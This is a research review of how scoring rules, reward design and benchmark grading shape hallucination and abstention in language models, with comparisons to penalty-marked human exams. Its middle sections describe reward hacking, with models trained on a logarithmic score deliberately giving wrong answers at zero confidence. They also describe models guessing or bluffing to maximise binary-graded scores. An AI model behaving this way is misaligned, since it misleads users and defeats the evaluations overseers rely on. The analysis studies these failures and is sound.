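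When a logarithmic score with weight λ is added to the correctness reward, a model can do better on some questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer, whatever the value of λ. The logarithmic loss at stated confidence p is −ln(p) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong, and the difference between the two grows without limit as p approaches 0. With λ = 1, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if the model honestly states 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that the deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the honest one has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

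The table compares four rewards. Under each, a deliberate error with 0% confidence scores 0, so a negative entry means that the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested the hybrid in the last column, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness minus logarithmic loss | Hybrid |
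|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Damani and colleagues summarise their condition by saying that the scoring rule must be bounded. With a large enough λ, boundedness is sufficient, but it is stricter than necessary. The hybrid is unbounded, because the penalty for a wrong answer given with near certainty has no limit, yet its honest reward never falls as p rises. The condition only requires a limit on how much a model can lose when it is right but has stated a low confidence. The logarithmic score has no such limit, but excluding very low confidences fixes this. Tan and colleagues show that, with λ set to about 5.3 times the weight of the logarithmic loss, the reward is safe as long as the stated confidence stays above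 1/203.

The failure also requires the model to have a reliably wrong answer to give. On a true-or-false question with no option to abstain, the alternative to an answer with a 60% chance of being correct is one with a 40% chance. If the model states these probabilities honestly, the expected logarithmic loss is the same for both, so the reward for correctness makes the 60% answer the better choice. On a free-form question, the model can always give a reliably wrong answer, such as "Unknown".

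Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would do this. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1 with 0% confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 to nearly everything and its accuracy was zero. After training with the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. This problem did not appear when they trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. There, the model got 59.5% right with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

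Tan and colleagues found the problem in ordinary datasets. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with the binary reward, 9.6% with a doubled Brier score and 2.0% with the logarithmic score. On the easiest, it was 62.7%, 53.0% and 20.2%. As the theory predicts, the model gave up proportionally more often on the questions it was least likely to get right, and more often under the logarithmic score, which has the higher break-even point.

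The theory doesn't predict every training result. On the DeepMath-103K mathematics problems, both of these rewards drove the same model's accuracy to practically zero. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either, because the theorem identifies the policy with the highest reward, but a training run may never reach it. The hybrid reached just 33% on the easiest DeepMath problems, against 53% for the binary reward.

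### Thresholds averaged into a Brier score

Damani and colleagues ask the model to state its confidence as a number and score that number, while Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold and letting it answer or abstain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that averaging the second kind of reward over thresholds gives the first.

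Suppose a scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, with t equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model states a confidence q without knowing t, and the software submits the model's answer if q is above t and abstains otherwise. If the answer is right, the model receives 1 for every threshold below q and t for every threshold above q, for an average of q + (1 − q²)/2. If the answer is wrong, it receives 0 for every threshold below q and t for every threshold above q, for an average of (1 − q²)/2.

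Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both cases are then

cq + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ [1 + c − (q − c)²].

The step works because c² = c when c is 0 or 1. The expression in brackets is correctness minus the Brier score, plus 1. At 60% confidence, a right answer averages 0.92 and a wrong one 0.32 on both sides of the equation. Adding 1 and halving do not change which response is best, so the two rewards are equivalent. Wu and colleagues use rewards of 1, 2t − 1 and −1, which removes the added 1 and the halving, leaving exactly correctness minus the Brier score.

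The identity means that training a model on the Brier score prepares it for a reader whose confidence threshold is unknown and as likely to be 10% as 99%. Wu and colleagues turned to this approach after they tried training a model with a different threshold stated in each prompt and found that its refusals hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) keeps the stated threshold, arguing that the model can then decide whether to answer without an outside system to compare its confidence with the threshold.

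Gneiting and Raftery present Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of decisions like these, each with its own threshold. Equal weights give the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives each threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues derived a reward from these weights but cut the weights off near both ends to keep the reward finite.

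Tan and colleagues extended the result to rewards that combine correctness with confidence. A reward meets the weak form of their conditions if and only if it is a weighted average over thresholds plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong, with the constant for right answers at least as large. The binary reward belongs to this family because it gives no weight to any threshold and consists only of the constant for right answers.

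The average over thresholds depends on how the rewards are written. For a single known threshold t, giving t for an abstention is equivalent to deducting t/(1 − t) for an error. But converting the first scheme into the second requires dividing by 1 − t, which makes the differences between rewards 10 times larger when the threshold is 0.9 and 100 times larger when it is 0.99. Averaging the penalty scheme equally over thresholds therefore gives much more weight to readers with high thresholds.

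*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on estimating the confidence of AI agents, uses the resulting score. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, the same as Tan and colleagues' hybrid. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under correctness minus the Brier score. At 99.9% confidence, it loses about 5.9, compared with just under 1. The paper warns that a single wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate a model's whole score.

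Both rewards are strictly proper, so a model that always reported its true confidence would have no reason to behave differently under one than under the other. Real models report inaccurate confidence, and the two rewards penalize these errors differently. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% or 40% instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under the Brier version. Under the hybrid, stating 80% lowers it by about 0.08 and stating 40% by about 0.04, so a model that is unsure of its own confidence does better by erring on the low side.

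## How right-or-wrong grading is said to keep hallucination alive

Kalai and colleagues explain first how hallucination originates in pretraining, then why it survives later training. They base the first explanation on theorems and the second on a short proof, a survey of benchmarks, and some assumptions about how developers choose between models.

### Errors from error-free text

Pretraining aims to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does this well must make certain errors, even if it was trained only on true statements. A model that only repeated those statements word for word, or answered "I don't know" to everything, would make no errors, but it would not match the probabilities well.

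Their proof compares writing text with a simpler task, answering the question "Is this response valid?" Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. We count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as an "error" if not. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and err the probability that a text it generates is false. Then

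err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their share of real text. It concerns the model's probabilities for whole texts, not any confidence the model states beside an answer.

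The factor of 2 arises because a false text above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model can also fail the test by giving true texts too little probability. If it is calibrated, the texts below the threshold must still receive their proper total probability. The true ones can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the false ones get the rest.

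Spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely mistakes a misspelt word for a valid one, and the bound allows a very low error rate. A birthday that never appeared in training follows no pattern, so the model does no better than chance on it. In that case err_iiv is close to one half, and the lower bound on the error rate is close to 100%. Poor representations can also cause errors. DeepSeek-V3 splits "DEEPSEEK" into chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count.

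The bound is weak unless δ is small, but pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training should correct this. Later training no longer aims to improve those predictions. Kalai and his co-authors point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as measured by δ, but that would not be a problem.

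### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Eight give Einstein's, and the other two give the birthdays of two less famous people. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, because it is a share of all ten statements rather than of the three distinct facts.

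The singleton rate is the share of examples seen exactly once. Alan Turing devised it as an estimate of the probability that the next example will be new, and it is a good one. With a singleton rate of 20%, about one in five further statements would give a birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives dates for these people as often as real text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

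In the setting that Kalai and colleagues analyse, any training algorithm produces a model that satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

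That figure is rounded and assumes a very large amount of text. With a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving 19% before subtracting δ. With a million examples, the third term alone is about 12 points, and the bound falls to 8%. With ten thousand, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

The bound can't be raised much, because a simple algorithm nearly meets it. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is just below the singleton rate, apart from a small sampling term.

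The example also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is only a partial remedy. Extra abstentions lower the singleton rate because they are included in N. But the model learns from them how often writers admit ignorance, and that doesn't depend on which birthdays the model has seen.

The theorem assumes that facts are independent of each other, that each can be written in only one way, and that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. The last assumption is unrealistic, and Kalai and his co-authors expect higher error rates where it fails. The singleton rate also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these are usually mentioned in many places. The proposed explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. However, Kalai and his co-authors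 report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### How leaderboards score an abstention

Later training can teach a model to abstain, so why released models still hallucinate needs another explanation. The proposed one is that leaderboards use binary grading, developers want their models to score well on them, and the models therefore guess instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove only that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining under binary grading (Observation 1). Their survey documents that leaderboards mostly grade this way. They largely assume the remaining steps, though there is some evidence for them.

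Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks, which they found through four leaderboards in June 2025. Eight come from two leaderboards that combine benchmarks made by others. HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard that the HELM evaluation project lists first, has five, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, for models with downloadable weights, has six, with three appearing on both. The other two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), have their own leaderboards.

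| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice in many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | Partial |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Open LLM | None |
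| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | Own | None |
| HLE | Expert questions in many fields | Own | None |

Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining, although IFEval combines several right-or-wrong checks into one score. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a "fair" response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and his co-authors infer from these instructions that "I don't know" may score below a hallucination even on WildBench, but they did not submit abstentions to test this.

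Several of the benchmarks also use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the correct one. These graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, chosen for influence rather than at random. The HELM project alone has hundreds of evaluations, and some outside its main leaderboard accept "I don't know". For some of the ten, the missing credit for abstaining hardly matters to the argument. IFEval includes tasks like writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and a model that fails has not stated a falsehood about the world. The survey supports the claim that prominent leaderboards mostly treat errors and abstentions alike, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination results.

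The *Nature* version, published in April 2026, has the same ten benchmarks and the same count. Its access dates are still from June 2025, so it does not show whether anything changed in the ten months before publication.

### Changes in scoring since 2025

Some evaluations now report more than accuracy. The *Nature* paper mentions that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Ravikumar lists a live factuality leaderboard that shows models' hedging rates alongside their accuracy.

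Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, made the change with the most influence on a general ranking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's own test of factual knowledge, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Artificial Analysis included the test in version 4.0 of the index, alongside GPQA Diamond and HLE. VentureBeat reported that leading models had become too good at the older tests for the results to distinguish between them, and this was the main reason for the overhaul, rather than hallucination.

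By November 2026 the index had reached version 5.0.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it, with accuracy counting for 10% and the "non-hallucination rate" for 5%. Knowing more answers therefore counts twice as much as avoiding false ones. The index does not use the test's score that deducts points for wrong answers.

Five tests that count only complete successes make up half of the index. One is HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE and the only test in the index that directly succeeds one of the ten surveyed benchmarks. Its instructions call for a stated confidence with each answer, but the index uses only whether the answer is correct.

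A few newer tests give a zero for particular faults. AutomationBench-AA, which is 5% of the index, has models carry out office tasks in simulated business software. A model's score is the share of its objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Harvey LAB-AA, a separate test of legal work, gives no credit for a task if the model's work contains a material hallucination.

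These rules discourage fabrication less than a deduction would. A model with a good legal memo has a reason to leave out a doubtful citation, because it could lose the credit for everything else. But a model that doesn't know how to do the task loses nothing by making something up, because declining would also score zero.

Ravikumar concluded in September 2026 that the dominant benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. His four examples, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, are a poor guide to current practice, since none of them is in the Artificial Analysis index. The index supports his conclusion better, because it now rewards abstention over error but only in a small part of the total score, and people repeat the total. Raschka (2026), for instance, copies it onto the cards in his online gallery of language models. He also adds a four-part profile of his own, in which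 the non-hallucination rate makes up a fifth of one part.

### From scores to models

Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. They present no data on how companies make these decisions, but they do show that companies care about the surveyed benchmarks. Google included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE in its published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has published results for these and others.

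There is also some evidence that developers adapt models to leaderboards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, cites research suggesting that a model's Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to that platform instead of general ability. However, Arena ranks models by users' votes, so this research does not show whether developers also adapt models to accuracy scores.

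An experiment in the *Nature* paper shows what a developer who looked only at accuracy would lose by making a model more cautious. Kalai and his co-authors gave four models the SimpleQA questions without saying how they would score the answers. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

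| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The paper gives accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1. The error rates here are the difference between the two, so rounding may put them off by a point.)

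The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, by 3 to 13 points, because some of the withheld answers were right. For every model, a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would reject the check, while one who deducted a point for each error would adopt it. The experiment shows that the two scores conflict, but not that any company has rejected such a method for that reason.

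A developer can care about error rates even when the main score ignores them. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 22% right, but it abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. In OpenAI's announcement of their research, Kalai and colleagues use the two models to show that grading by accuracy favours the model that guesses. But OpenAI still released the more cautious model, so its slightly lower score on this benchmark was evidently no obstacle.

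The same announcement includes the caveat that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". An indirect effect through developers' choices is plausible, but nobody has compared developers who follow accuracy scoreboards with developers who don't. The models might guess for other reasons, such as poorly calibrated confidence.

Benchmarks can affect a model more directly when developers also train on them. Ravikumar cites GSM8K, whose math problems are used for both testing and reinforcement learning. He therefore expects changes to benchmark scoring to affect which models developers select, but to affect training itself only where a benchmark doubles as training data. He also notes that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, which suggests that developers can offset the incentive before leaderboards change their scoring.

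### Why not another hallucination test

Researchers have already built many tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an ideal one would have little effect while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of starting too many answers with "Certainly". One test for that habit would be enough, because a model can drop the word without losing points on other tests, whereas abstaining does lose points on them. Suppose a leaderboard adds up ten tests of 100 questions each, and on each test a model is unsure of 20 answers and would guess two of them correctly. Nine tests use binary grading, so guessing adds two points on each, or 18 in all. The tenth is a hallucination test that deducts a point for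 each error, so guessing gains two points but loses 18, a net loss of 16. A model that always guesses when unsure still finishes two points ahead of one that always abstains.

A harsher hallucination test could reverse this result. With a three-point deduction, a model that guessed would lose 52 points on the tenth test, and the cautious model would win easily. But the leaderboard would have to include the test and give it full weight. Developers can ignore a test outside the main rankings. Kalai and his co-authors therefore propose adding penalties to benchmarks that developers already follow, such as SWE-bench, and stating those penalties in the instructions.

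The calculation also assumes that a model guesses equally often on every test. A model that could tell which test it was taking might abstain on the tenth and guess on the other nine, and so get the best score on all of them. Stating the penalty makes this adjustment legitimate, since the aim is a model that guesses when guessing is harmless and abstains otherwise. But stating penalties on tests doesn't settle what the model should do when no penalty is given, and the *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions.

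## Students and models told that wrong answers cost points

Examiners have deducted marks for wrong answers for decades, and studies of their students show how the same test-taker responds when only the announced scoring changes. Researchers now test language models in a similar way by stating the penalty in the prompt. Both students and models respond to penalties, but they often don't follow the rule of answering only when their confidence is above the threshold set by the penalty.

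### Penalties in human exams

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, used to give 1 point for a right answer, deduct a quarter point for a wrong one and give 0 for a blank. With five choices per question, a random guess had an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as a blank. Many people called the deduction a "guessing penalty". Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) notes that the College Board, which runs the exam, never used that name. An exam cannot penalise guessing itself, because the scorer sees only whether an answer is right or wrong.

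Education researchers call this method formula scoring and a plain count of correct answers number-right scoring. Formula scoring usually deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n choices. For example, the cell biology exam in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* deducted 1 point on two-choice questions, 0.5 with three choices, 0.33 with four and 0.25 with five. These penalties set the confidence threshold at 1/n, which was 0.2 on the old SAT.

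A threshold of 1/n never makes a blank the better choice, because the most likely of n options has a probability of at least 1/n, as in the proof of Observation 1. If a student can rule out one of five options and picks among the other four at random, she gains 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points on average. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that for anyone who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as omitting. Formula scoring only reduces the expected gain from blind guessing to zero. Kalai et al. propose thresholds of 0.5 and above for language models, which are far more demanding because even the most likely answer may fall below them.

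### Who leaves a question blank

Medical schools in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom have used formula scoring in progress tests, which hold students in every year to the final-year standard. A question-mark option lets students say they don't know without losing points, as they would for a wrong answer. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* explains that risk-averse students tend to choose it even when they have partial knowledge, while bolder students answer more questions. Two students with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores.

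Some of this difference follows gender. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* covers exams in which students mark each statement true or false or abstain. In the 15 exams with the largest gender gaps, women abstained 3% more than men and got 3% fewer answers right, with no significant difference in wrong answers. The men's extra answers evidently gained them points and lost them very few. Because the researchers selected exams with the largest gaps, these results don't represent the average exam. But *A study of gender-specific differences in online platform in medical education* cites Baldiga and Pekkarinen, who found that women left more questions unanswered under a penalty despite comparable knowledge.

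The pattern isn't universal. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no significant gender difference on its tests with deductions. The answer format also matters. In elimination testing, students cross out options they believe are wrong, so they can get credit for partial knowledge without committing to one answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that students left fewer questions blank under this format than under negative marking. On an exam where negative marking had produced a gap between men and women in questions left blank, elimination testing narrowed it.

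According to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, examiners who deduct points for wrong answers usually want to remove the noise that lucky guesses add to scores, and want future doctors to recognise what they don't know. Under number-right scoring, students answer nearly every question and get no practice at recognising gaps in their knowledge.

Penalizing wrong answers makes the score measure boldness as well as knowledge. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* gives this as a reason for number-right scoring, which also gives students credit for partial knowledge. *The don't know option in progress testing* found that offering a "don't know" option weakened the test's construct validity, or how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. The paper describes the choice as one between the bias of formula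 scoring and the random error of number-right scoring. Examiners can reduce random error by adding questions, but this doesn't reduce the bias, because a longer test doesn't make students less timid.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel favoured number-right scoring. They argued that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for students who misjudge their own uncertainty or who want something other than the highest expected score. Number-right scoring works reasonably well for all of them because the best advice is always to answer.

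The College Board made the same decision in 2014, when it announced that a redesigned SAT would count only correct answers. Education Week (2014) reported that the College Board wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and have students give their best answer to every question. Inside Higher Ed described how students strategized about whether they had eliminated enough options to make a guess worthwhile. The redesign also cut the choices per question from five to four. Together, the two changes raised the expected score of a random guess from 0 to 0.25 points.

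These reasons are weaker for language models. A wrong answer on an exam misleads nobody, so an examiner who only wants to measure knowledge can encourage guessing. A chatbot's wrong answer may mislead the person who asked, so a benchmark should also measure the chatbot's tendency to answer when unsure. However, it is hard to write instructions that either students or models will follow.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gave GPT-4 questions from the JEE, an Indian engineering entrance exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 308 marks when its prompt left out the marking scheme, but only 198 when the prompt included the scheme and allowed it to skip questions. Caution alone can't explain the drop, because a more cautious test-taker would lose fewer marks to wrong answers. GPT-4's deductions rose from 181 to 206, while the marks it earned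 before deductions fell from 489 to 404.

### The open-rubric experiment

Newer models respond better to being told how they will be scored. After their closed-rubric test on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues gave the same four models the same questions with an open rubric. They told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold t, and that abstaining would earn t of a point. The thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

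They again compared the models' ordinary answers with the consistency check, which abstains when two answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
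| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows the loss of accuracy already described. The check raises every score under the open rubrics, and Kalai and colleagues report the same result at the two higher penalties. They conclude that open rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt the check.

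The table also shows that, with a penalty of 1 and no check, telling the models about the penalty was enough alone to raise their scores per 100 questions by 3 points for Gemini, 13 for GPT-5, 20 for Grok and 7 for Claude. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, so they were responding to its value and not only to permission to abstain.

Without the check, all four models answered too often when the penalty was 3 or 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't apply the threshold to their estimates, and the scores alone don't show which.

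Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the rubric instructed it to answer every question, about a third of which it had previously declined. The other three models had already answered at least 93% of the questions, and their accuracy hardly changed. Kalai and colleagues' description of language models as "always in exam mode" fits those three well but not Claude.

### What the announcement adds

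The L = 0 rubric includes an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the abstaining check with a prompt to pick the better of two answers. This gained one or two points per 100 questions. The replacement is a reasonable way to follow the instruction, but its gain doesn't show that the abstaining check, which still couldn't raise accuracy, would improve scores under an open rubric without a penalty.

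The check also raises scores under a hidden penalty of 1, by 7 to 23 points per 100 questions. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the study's code, notes that the closed-rubric answers need collecting only once, because anyone can rescore them at a different penalty. With a penalty of 3, the rounded figures in the table imply that the check would raise Gemini's score from about −0.13 to 0.34 and Claude's from about −0.53 to −0.26. A benchmark could therefore encourage this kind of caution without changing its questions.

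Announcing the penalty also lets a model adapt to it. A hidden penalty of 1 suits only readers who want a 50% threshold, and it penalises a model that has reasonably assumed a different threshold. GPT-5-mini, for example, trails the older o4-mini in ordinary accuracy because it often abstains, but it moved slightly ahead when both were told to guess.

The experiment shows which version of a finished system a scoreboard would rank higher. It involved no training, so it can't show whether training on open rubrics would produce a model that abstains when it should. The check also requires two answers and a comparison, and the researchers did not adjust the scores for the extra computation. A smaller uncertainty is which model they tested, because the code guide lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5.

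### Stakes without a rule

The *Nature* rubric states both when a model should abstain and how many points it will earn. Other researchers have stated only the points and left the model to work out the threshold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models from 2024 and four-option multiple-choice questions. Its harshest ordinary rule gave 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only above 89% confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, telling the models about the rule raised their average score from −3.66 to −3.47, still below the 0 they would have scored by refusing every question.

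In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was the best choice on every question. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They also refused some questions under rules that gave even a random guess a positive expected score.

The models could do the necessary arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the science question with a simple gamble on four options, the models refused the unfavorable bet 93% to 99% of the time. Wu, Tam and colleagues suggest that the models can answer questions, estimate confidence and compare expected values, but have trouble combining these skills.

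Results were similar with newer models and much larger penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models about penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 25, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question.

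*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and also asked the models how confident they were. The models' abstention rate on Humanity's Last Exam hardly changed, even though at the highest penalty a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

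Stated confidence also stayed flat. A calibrated model should behave this way, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right, though Wang and colleagues count it as another failure to take costs into account. The failure was in deciding whether to answer. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%, far below the threshold of at least 91% needed to justify answering. Its choices matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

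This result also limits how much overconfidence can explain. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on the same test, so high confidence may be part of why it answered. GPT-5-nano did not report confidence that high but still answered.

Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the models' guessing to training, and argue that prompts cannot override thousands of updates that favoured any answer over none. Their prompt experiment is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because the 11 models differ in many ways besides their rewards and the researchers did not vary the training of any of them. The gambling test suggests a different explanation, that the models fail to combine skills they have. Both explanations make it unlikely that the models guess because they have worked out that guessing raises their expected score. If they had, they would have guessed less when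 clearly told of a penalty.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on multiple-choice questions with a small penalty, the classic deduction of 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer when there are n options. Ranking the models by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. As with the SAT, answering under this rule never has a lower expected score than abstaining, so the GPT-5 models followed the better strategy.

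The same arithmetic explains the stable ranking. If every model answers every question and n is fixed, a model with accuracy a scores a − (1 − a)/(n − 1), which increases linearly with a, so the order of the models cannot change. The experiment shows that this traditional penalty is too weak to separate careful models from guessers, but larger penalties might still do so.

### How much depends on the wording

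Models use confidence when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then offered the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or other features did. They also changed the internal activity associated with confidence in a second model, Gemma 3. Gemma 3 abstained on 66.5% of questions when they strengthened the low-confidence pattern and on 7% when they strengthened the high-confidence pattern.

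They then told the models to abstain below a confidence threshold that ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, whereas it had barely changed in tests that stated only points. The prompt spelled out the steps: choose an answer, privately rate the chance that it is correct, compare this with the threshold, and then answer or abstain. It set no penalty, so the models could follow the rule without calculating an expected score.

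Even so, the models did not follow the rule closely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model with consistent probability estimates would never abstain at that threshold.

The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma 3 did respond to the threshold with that paraphrase, but a user who wrote the original prompt would have seen very little of this response.

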